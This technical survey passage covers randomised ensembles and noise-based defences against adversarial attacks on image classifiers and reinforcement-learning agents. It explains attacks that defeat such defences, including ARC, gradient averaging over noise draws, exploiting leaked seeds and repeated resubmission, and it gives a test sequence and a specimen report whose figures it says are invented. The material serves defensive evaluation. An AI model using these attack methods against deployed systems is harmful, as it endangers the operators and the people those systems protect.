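An ensemble that averages the scores of A and B might do better or worse than the mixture. If the intact policy's scores always outweigh the fooled one's, the ensemble earns 10 against either single-sensor attack and has no random draw to keep secret. If they don't, it earns 0, and an attacker who has the weights can find this out in advance.

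### When mixing beats a single classifier

Most of the theory about mixtures comes from image classification, where the system makes one decision per input. The measure of robustness is the adversarial risk, which is the average probability of an error when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. The attacker knows the mixture's members and their probabilities but not which member is drawn.

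Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, under certain assumptions, for any deterministic classifier h₁ there is a mixture that does better against attack. The classifiers sort inputs into two classes, and the attacker gains 1 for each error but loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input they alter. The mixture combines h₁ with h₂, the classifier that does best on the inputs produced by the best attack on h₁. If the mixture uses h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ the rest of the time, the attacker's best score is lower than against h₁ alone.

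This works because the perturbations that fool h₁ generally don't fool h₂. Adding h₂ creates new targets, but an attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ for attacking, so it isn't worth making. The proof depends on this penalty. Without it, mixing sometimes can't improve on the best deterministic classifier.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a handful of points near a boundary between two classes. An attacker can push 8 of them across. Moving the boundary prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, which leaves 7. Choosing at random between the two classifiers makes 6 of the original 8 attacks succeed only half the time and adds 3 new ones that also succeed half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed. The gain in this example is small, and the theorem doesn't give its size in general.

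### How far mixing can lower the risk

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the members' adversarial risks, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing beats the better member if and only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture then uses each member half the time, and its risk is

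(η₁ + η₂ − P)/2.

For example, if the two members have risks of 0.4 and 0.5 and P is 0.3, the mixture's risk is 0.3. If P is only 0.05, using the first member alone is better, with a risk of 0.4.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a general lower bound on the risk of larger mixtures. If the members' risks in ascending order are η₁ to η_M, the mixture's risk is at least the smallest value of η_k/k for any choice of probabilities. With risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, these values are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, so the mixture's risk is at least 0.2.

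To reach that limit, the members would have to fail in a very favorable pattern. Suppose the attacker can fool at least one member on 60% of inputs, but never more than one with the same perturbation. If all three members are equally likely to act, each attack on those inputs succeeds a third of the time, and the risk is 0.6/3 = 0.2. If instead a single perturbation fools every member that can be fooled on a given input, the mixture's risk is the average of the members' risks, 0.5, and the operator would do better using the first member alone.

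A weak extra member doesn't lower the limit. A fourth classifier with a risk of 0.9 gives 0.9/4 = 0.225, which is above 0.2. Its risk would have to be below 0.8 to lower the limit.

Real mixtures have fallen far short of the limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one small network trained on attacked images classified 42.0% correctly under attack. A mixture of five such networks, trained separately from different initial weights, reached 45.8%. Training each new member on attacks against the existing mixture gave 47.4%. If all five members had the single network's risk of 0.58, the limit would be a risk of 0.116, or an accuracy of about 88%. The gap indicates that many perturbations fooled several members at once.

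The two designs did almost equally well in a comparison that used four larger networks. An averaged ensemble scored 52.15% under attack and a mixture 52.13%, compared with 48.7% for a single network. The mixture needed a quarter of the computation because it ran one network per image instead of four, but only the mixture's score depends on keeping the draw secret. The operator also can't simply switch between the designs. When Dbouk and Shanbhag sampled from five networks trained for averaging with another team's method, the best probabilities in one case left out the last network.

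### An attack that aimed between the members

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture, and their results looked much better than these. They trained one network on attacked images, then trained a second on images crafted to fool the first, and used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 55% under attack, compared with 42% for the first network alone.

The later limit rules this out. The second network had no protection against attacks on itself, so its risk was essentially 1, and the first network's risk was at least 0.58. With two members, the lower limit on a mixture's risk is the smaller of 0.58 and 1/2, so no mixture of these networks could score above 50%.

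Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, had already found the error by examining the attack. Pinot and colleagues had adapted PGD to the mixture by following the gradient of the members' average loss. For simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a single imaginary classifier that lies between the real members, and a perturbation computed against the imaginary classifier may fool none of the real ones.

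Suppose an observation is two numbers and the attacker can move it by a total distance of 1. Member 1 fails if the first number rises by at least 0.8, and member 2 fails if the second does. Raising either number by 1 fools one member, so the attack succeeds half the time. A step along the average gradient is diagonal and raises both numbers by only 0.71, which fools neither member. A tester who used only this gradient attack would wrongly conclude that the mixture is perfectly robust.

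The corrected attack, ARC, attacks the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to act. It uses that member's gradients to estimate the nearest point at which the member's answer would change. It then adds a large enough step toward that point to the current perturbation and scales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's expected accuracy is no higher than before. After going through all the members, it starts again from the current perturbation. In the example, ARC fools member 1 first. It can then fool member 2 instead, but not both, so it gives the correct accuracy of 50%.

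A CIFAR-10 mixture trained with the method of Pinot and colleagues kept 61.1% accuracy under the standard attack but only 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone scored 45.7%, so adding the second made the system less robust. Mixtures built from four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. Running the standard attack from ten random starting points didn't expose the problem, because a better search doesn't help when the attack has the wrong target. Accuracy was even slightly higher, at 63.0%.

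Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, provided all members classify the unperturbed input correctly. ARC may not find the worst perturbation, and for deep networks it relies on approximations. A mixture's accuracy under ARC is therefore an upper bound on its true robustness.

### Switching policies between episodes

A policy makes many decisions, and the defender can observe the return of each episode, so it can also learn which member of the ensemble performs best against the current attacker. Every stochastic policy is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones, as explained earlier, but that mixture may contain an enormous number of policies. Liu and colleagues instead train a small set of policies, draw one for each episode and adjust the probabilities according to the returns.

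The set should contain no dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others earns at least as much against every attacker. Suppose policy P earns 10 without an attack and 2 under attack, and policy Q earns 6 either way. An equal mixture of P and Q earns 8 and 4, so a third policy that earns 7 and 3 adds nothing.

Liu and colleagues build the set one policy at a time, training each new policy together with an attacker. The attacker is trained to maximise the new policy's advantage over the existing set, rather than to minimise that policy's return. Training stops when the largest advantage found is small.

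During use, every policy starts with the same probability of being chosen. After each episode, the program divides the return by the probability of the policy that acted and adds the result to that policy's total. If a policy with a probability of 0.2 gets a return of 300, its total rises by 1,500. The division makes up for the four episodes in five when the policy doesn't act. Each policy's new probability is then proportional to e^(cR), where R is its total and c is a small constant.

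The method comes with a bound on regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by using the best possible policy in every episode, against the same attacks. The average regret per episode is at most

2H √(K log K / T) + gap,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, K the number of policies in the set and T the number of episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so H is also the highest possible return. The gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. With five policies, the first term is about 20% of the highest return after 800 episodes and 6% after 10,000. During the first 32 episodes it is over 100%, so the bound says nothing.

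Low regret doesn't guarantee a good return. If an attacker alters both of the warehouse robot's sensors, both of its policies earn 0. The robot then has no regret relative to the better policy, but it still fails on every trip.

The gap can also be hard to close. Liu and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions in which the attacker chooses at each step whether to show the true state or the other one. An episode of H steps has 2^H possible attack patterns, and any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of one step's reward. For ten steps, a smaller gap requires at least 1,024 policies.

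The simulated robots were much easier. The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, generally the most robust single-policy method tested. The attack is PA-AD, the planning attack described earlier.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, under attack | Set of five, no attack | Set of five, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,579 | 3,652 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
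| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The gains under attack were large for Walker2d and Ant, but smaller than the variation between episodes for Hopper and HalfCheetah. Sets of up to three policies were enough to beat the single-policy methods, and training took about twice as long.

These scores are for an agent that has already spent up to 800 episodes adapting to an attacker that doesn't change. That many episodes is practical in simulation, but a delivery robot that fails hundreds of times while it adapts would be of little use. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker that switched on and off. On Ant, their agent's average return stayed above that of the single-policy methods.

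Adapting also makes the agent more predictable. As one policy outperforms the rest, its probability approaches 1, and an attacker who has seen the returns can guess which policy will act. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a similar scheme for drones, which switches between policies trained at different attack strengths, and proves that the choice converges on the policy that the attack affects least. Both schemes protect the agent much more by finding a suitable policy than by hiding which one it uses. An operator who also needs to hide the choice could set a minimum probability for every policy, which would lower the agent's return somewhat.

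### Drawing per step or per episode

The program can draw a new ensemble member at every step instead of once per episode. The better choice depends on what the attacker can observe and whether a single failure is fatal.

In one example, an episode has ten steps and the agent uses a mixture of two policies, each with probability 1/2. At each step, the attacker chooses between two perturbations, each of which defeats a different policy. In the first version of the task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the attack fails. In the second, one successful attack ends the episode.

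| Task and type of draw | Attacker repeats one perturbation | Attacker learns from each step |
|---|---|---|
| Losses add up, draw per episode | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Losses add up, draw per step | 5 points | 5 points |
| One failure is fatal, draw per episode | 50% finish | 0% finish |
| One failure is fatal, draw per step | 0.1% finish | 0.1% finish |

If the agent draws one policy per episode, the attacker learns which policy is acting from whether the first perturbation succeeds, and chooses the right perturbation from then on. Drawing a new policy at every step makes that knowledge useless for the next step. But if one failure is fatal, drawing at every step gives the attacker ten chances to guess right, and the agent is very unlikely to survive them all. Neither method helps much against an attacker who can act at every step, so this agent needs more robust policies in its ensemble.

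Frequent switching can also do damage when nobody is attacking. If a car's policies disagree about which side of an obstacle to pass on, the car may swerve back and forth until it hits the obstacle. If the members have memory, the program must run all of them at every step to keep their memories up to date, so the mixture loses its advantage in computation. A compromise is to draw a new policy only when switching is safe, such as after the car has passed the obstacle.

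The best probabilities for a mixture depend on where episodes start. A mixture that draws once per episode has to remember its choice, so the earlier results about policies without memory don't cover it. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) show that no policy in the three-state example described earlier is the most robust from every starting state, even if it can use the whole history. They also give the first algorithm that finds nearly optimal strategies with memory for both the agent and the attacker, given the probabilities of the starting states. They ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, with a lookahead of 12 steps in Freeway.

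### Recent tests in reinforcement learning

Few researchers have tested ensembles as a defence for trained agents. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested an averaged ensemble on a DQN agent in a motorway simulator. The agent has only one policy, and the ensemble consists of three filters that clean up its observations. One adds a little random noise. Another is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the observation and reconstructs it. The third keeps only the main patterns found in normal driving data. The policy acts on the average of the three filtered observations.

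| | Return, motorway | Collision rate | Return, merging traffic | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.6 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.9 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, best single filter | 7.2 | 0.26 | 8.1 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.4 | 0.09 | 11.5 | 0.02 |

The average did much better than any filter alone, perhaps because the filters make different errors. But the attack computed its gradient through the policy without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate the gradient through all three, since two are fixed functions and the third only adds noise. Mohan and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, so even the noise was repeatable. The results show that the filters help against an attacker who doesn't know about them, which is a much easier test than one against an attacker with full access.

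Other work uses ensembles only to improve training. *UACER* (2025) trains several critics so that value estimates stay stable while an adversary disturbs the agent, and describes this use of ensembles in adversarial reinforcement learning as largely unexplored. These critics may make the policy more robust, but they don't make its actions harder to predict.

### Why members fail together

Ensemble members usually learn from the same simulator, rewards and observations, and often share an architecture, so they tend to pick up the same misleading cues and have the same gaps in their experience. Different initial weights don't change this much, and attacks often carry over between separately trained policies, as the Atari tests showed. Using a different architecture doesn't guarantee protection either, since the transformer version of KataGo lost to the same kind of attack as the original. Sharing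 components makes the problem worse. If all members receive the same processed camera image, one weakness in the processing affects them all.

Making the members of an ensemble more robust can also make them more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this for image classifiers trained so that their outputs change less when the input changes. Each network became more robust, but attacks on one network worked on the others more often, which reduced the benefit of the ensemble. An operator who applies the robust training described earlier to every member should therefore remeasure their shared failures.

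Testers usually craft attacks on one member at a time and count how often they work on the others, as *CEAR* (2026) does for image classifiers. For policies, the tester can fill in a table like the warehouse robot's, showing each member's return under the strongest attack on every other member. If an attack on A also sharply lowers B's return, mixing the two will gain little.

A mixture can be vulnerable even when attacks on one member rarely fool the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag examined three networks that another team had trained to fail on different perturbations. Attacks on a network always fooled it, but each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted another member. On these figures, an equal mixture should score about 58% against an attack on any one member. ARC, an attack that targeted all three networks together, reduced the mixture's accuracy to 15%.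 Its perturbations fooled between two and three networks on average.

The tester therefore also needs an attack on the whole mixture. If the members choose from a list of actions, the tester can use ARC to try to find one perturbation that changes several members' actions. If the attacker plans ahead or acts as an opponent, the tester can train the attacker against the mixture, drawing a member at random for each episode.

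The results also help a tester choose the probabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag do this for classifiers by attacking the mixture, counting how often each member fails, and moving probability away from the members that fail most. They then attack the new mixture and repeat. A tester can do the same with policies by measuring lost return instead of counting errors.

If a mixture's worst return is no higher than that of its best single member, the operator should deploy that member alone, since it is easier to maintain and has no random draw to keep secret.

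## Testing a randomised defence

Policies that rely on sampling, input noise or a random choice of network are harder to test than deterministic ones, because the same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Randomness can also weaken the tester's attack without making the policy more robust. Most research on this problem concerns image classifiers, but its methods also apply to agents.

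### Why a single gradient misleads

Suppose a policy adds fresh noise to each observation before it acts. An attacker can compute the gradient for one draw of the noise, but the policy will act on another. Suppose a small increase in one input lowers the right action's lead by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 across draws. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. If the variation is roughly normal, a single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time.

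If every input behaves like this, the attack moves 63% of them the right way and 37% the wrong way, so it has about a quarter of its possible effect. The harmful perturbation still exists, and an attacker can find it by averaging the gradient over more draws of the noise. A tester who sees only the weaker attack might wrongly conclude that the noise protects the policy.

| Draws averaged | Inputs moved the wrong way | Share of the possible effect |
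|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 10 | 15% | 71% |
| 30 | 3% | 93% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | over 99% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this remedy, called expectation over transformation, to break several randomised defences. Let L(x, r) be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, where x is the input and r stands for the random draws. The attacker follows the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

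∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, r)] ≈ (1/m) Σ_j ∇ₓ L(x, r_j).

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws m fresh noise samples, r₁ to r_m, and averages the gradients computed with them. The attacker needs to know how the defence generates its noise, but not the seed.

One of the defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and it still classified 32.8% of images correctly. They thought attacking many more patterns was computationally impossible. Their perturbations worked on the patterns in the set but often failed on others. When Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked all ten times they tested it.

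If an agent's only randomness is in sampling its actions, the tester can calculate the average result of a perturbation exactly from the action probabilities the network outputs, without averaging over draws. Averaging over draws is necessary when the noise enters the observation or the network itself. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning does this averaging automatically, because the training runs over many episodes.

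Averaging can still point the attack in the wrong direction, as it did for the mixtures of classifiers. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a similar problem with defences that use a random process to clean up images, and get better results by concentrating on the random draws most vulnerable to attack.

### How many draws are enough

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. The noise seemed to raise accuracy under ordinary PGD from 65.4% to 70.3%. When they averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise was 62.7%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust. The defence had shown none of the five warning signs of misleading gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues, such as a one-step attack doing more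 harm than a longer one, so the absence of these signs is not enough to show that a defence works.

Some defences have so little randomness that an attacker can take more steps instead of averaging, because the errors in successive steps largely cancel. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on random resizing in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The original attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients, while theirs used 200 steps with one draw each. Both succeeded every time. Averaging helped when the noise was much heavier. An attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

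A tester can increase both the steps and the draws until the attack stops doing more harm. Doing so changes the measured accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found that DiffPure kept 69.0% accuracy against PGD with 20 steps and one draw per step, 56.0% with ten draws, and 48.9% with 200 steps and 20 draws. *ADBM* (2024) reduced the accuracy to 45.8% and found that further steps or draws made no difference. DiffPure's developers had reported about 71%.

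The tester should score the finished perturbation on fresh draws. Otherwise the result may only show that the perturbation fits the draws used to make it.

### Fixing the seed

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether randomised defences need to be random. They reset the seed of three such defences before every prediction, so that each defence always added the same noise.

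The fixed and random versions of randomised smoothing were about equally robust once each prediction combined the votes of five or more noisy copies of the input. The second defence, which cleans images with a network that scores how realistic they look, was almost equally robust with and without a fixed seed. DiffPure was the exception, keeping 88% accuracy in its original form but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the original.

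Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning rather than the randomness, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%. One reason to doubt this is that their attack was weak. They used the version of PGD in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, while PGD with averaged gradients left it with 46.8%. DiffPure classifies only about 89% of images correctly when nobody attacks it, so an attack that leaves it with 88% has barely reduced its accuracy.

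The jump from 67% to 83% is also suspicious, because a second noise pattern doesn't make the cleaning any better. But if the attack computes a gradient with one pattern and the defence then uses the other, the gradient may be misleading. An attacker who knew both patterns could have averaged the gradient over both.

Fixing the seed also changes the defence, whereas giving the attacker the actual draws does not. The defence now reuses one random pattern for every image, and the attack benefits only because its trial runs happen to repeat that pattern. To measure how much a leaked seed helps an attacker, a tester should leave the defence unchanged and vary only what the attacker knows. Lucas and colleagues left this to future work. They also reset only the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, which they describe as its one random component. The standard version adds more noise at each cleaning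 step, which the attacker may not have been able to predict.

### Giving the attacker the draws

Liu and colleagues ran the missing test on a smaller version of DiffPure. The attacker always had the weights, and in some tests also had the exact noise the defence was about to use.

| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
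| The noise added during cleaning | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Without the defence, the classifier scored 0% under the same attack. The defence added about 47 points, of which 30 depended on keeping the noise secret. Knowing only the initial noise barely helped the attacker, which fits the idea that the fixed-seed test may have left much of DiffPure's protection in place. In practice, one generator often supplies all the noise, so a leaked seed would reveal all of it.

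Liu and colleagues also gave an attacker 128 possible noise patterns without revealing which one the defence would use. A perturbation based on the average of all 128 did much less harm than one made for the pattern in use. Narrowing the seed to a short list is therefore far less useful than knowing it, at least when the attacker must choose a single perturbation. But an attacker who can watch a policy act can often work out which seed on the list is the right one.

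Training the cleaning network on attacked images raised accuracy whether or not the attacker knew the noise. An operator can therefore protect the seed and also make the defence depend less on it.

### When noise helps by causing mistakes

Randomness can also make a defence look better than it is if the tester reports the wrong measure. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes by their sign. The numbers in one class are normally distributed around −1 and those in the other around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 to each number. The table gives the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5.

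| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted for the shift | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The noisy classifier gives the fewest correct answers with or without an attack, although it looks the most robust in the last column. Removing its mistakes by adjusting the classifier and taking a vote also removes the apparent robustness.

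Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. When they retrained a classifier to handle a defence's random image transformations, its normal accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. A tester should therefore compare actual returns, as with robust training, and measure them after any retraining.

### Repeated attempts

A randomised defence that holds with probability 0.99 on each of 100 independent tries survives all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A deterministic defence always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attack.

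Testing each input once can't show how well a randomised defence withstands repeated tries. Suppose 99% of inputs survive one try. If every input has a 1% chance of failing on each try, only 37% survive 100 tries. If instead 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, 99% survive. In general, the share that survives N tries is the average of p^N over all inputs, where p is an input's probability of surviving one try. This share is never higher than the share that survives a single try.

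Lucas and colleagues used unaltered photographs to measure the effect on randomised smoothing. The attacker resubmitted each photograph until the classifier made a mistake. The random version did worse than the fixed-seed version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the photograph.

Many evaluations leave out this risk. Sharad and colleagues' formal attack model, for instance, doesn't let the attacker submit a second version of the same image. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluating each image only once understates the risk, and *DiffBreak* reports that defences like DiffPure collapse when the tester allows for resubmission. The tester also needs to run the unattacked inputs more than once, because a randomised defence sometimes fails on those too. *Keep It Real* (2025) says these chance errors are one reason such defences are hard to evaluate.

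An attacker with a copy of a deterministic policy can search offline for a perturbation that works and then reuse it. A deterministic defence is therefore safer than a randomised one against repeated attempts only if such perturbations are rare or hard to find.

### Which case a policy is in

Randomising can help if the operator cares about the average return and the opponent must commit to a move before the random draw, but it hurts if the opponent needs only one failure and can easily retry.

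| Policy | Is one failure enough? | Does the opponent commit before the draw? | Does randomising help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patrol routes | No, losses add up | Yes | Yes |
| Playing poker | No, winnings add up | Yes | Yes |
| Playing Go | No, results add up | No, the opponent sees each move | Very little |
| Approving payments | Yes | Yes, but can resubmit | No |
| Stopping a robot when a person is near | Yes | Yes, but gets a new chance at every step | No |

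Limiting retries can make randomising worthwhile even where an attacker needs the policy to fail only once. Gao and colleagues note that random defences make attacks harder for someone who can send only a few queries. Blocking exact repeats isn't enough to limit retries, because the attacker can change one pixel and try again.

### A test sequence

1. **No attack.** Run the policy for many episodes with fresh seeds. Record the share of episodes with a serious failure as well as the average return.
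2. **Random noise.** Alter the observations at random, using the same budget as the later attacks.
3. **White-box attack without the seed.** Give the attacker the weights and the way the policy generates its noise. Average the gradients where necessary, and add steps and draws until the harm levels off.
4. **White-box attack with the seed.** Copy the generator's state before each decision and restore it for every gradient calculation, so the attack uses the exact draw that the policy will use. First check that the copy predicts the policy's actions perfectly. An attacker could always ignore the seed, so if this attack does less harm than the previous one, it is faulty.
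5. **Repeated attempts.** Run the attack from test 3 several times from each starting position. Keep the environment's seed fixed and change the action seed. Do the same without an attack for comparison.
6. **A freshly trained opponent.** Train it against the complete policy at its deployed settings, with all the randomness switched on.

Lucas and colleagues also recommend testing a deterministic version of any randomised defence. This shows what the randomness contributes and allows a simple check on the attack. For this check, they try every point on a grid within a small slice of the possible perturbations, with one to six dimensions. On a defence known for misleading gradients, grid search found 95% of the images that any method could break, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92%.

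### A specimen report

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot adds noise to its observations and samples its actions. Its highest possible return is 100. The tester used 1,000 starting positions and, for the last column, made 20 attempts from each.

| Test | Average return | Collision in one attempt | Collision in at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92 | 0.2% | 3% |
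| Random noise | 90 | 0.3% | 4% |
| White-box, no seed, 1 draw per gradient | 81 | 2% | – |
| White-box, no seed, 32 draws | 68 | 6% | – |
| White-box, no seed, 128 draws | 67 | 6% | 45% |
| White-box, with the seed | 41 | 24% | – |
| Trained opponent, no seed | 58 | 9% | 60% |
| Deterministic version, white-box | 52 | 14% | 14% |

The robot loses only 2 points under random noise, so it should cope with ordinary sensor errors. It loses 11 points under the attack with one draw per gradient, and 24 when the attack uses 32 draws. A tester who stopped at one draw would have missed more than half of the damage. Increasing the number of draws from 32 to 128 makes almost no difference, so 32 were probably enough.

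Knowing the seed lets the attacker reduce the randomised policy's average return by 26 points, from 67 to 41. The deterministic version averages 52, so randomising gains 15 points while the seed is secret and loses 11 if it leaks. On average return alone, randomising is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below about 58%.

In a single attempt, the randomised version has a collision rate of 6%, compared with 14% for the deterministic one. Over 20 attempts from each starting position, 45% of positions produce at least one collision with the randomised version, while the deterministic figure remains 14%. If every position had the same 6% risk, 71% would have produced at least one collision. The observed 45% is lower because some positions are much more dangerous than others, so the tester should look at those first.

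The trained opponent lowers the return to 58 without altering the observations, so robust training alone may not fix this weakness. The operator should watch recordings of the robot's failures before retraining it.

If the operator can accept occasional collisions and mainly wants a high average return, the random version is the better choice, provided the seed is well protected. If one collision can injure someone and an attacker can keep trying, the deterministic version is safer. But a 14% collision rate is far too high for that use, and the robot needs more robust training before anyone deploys it.
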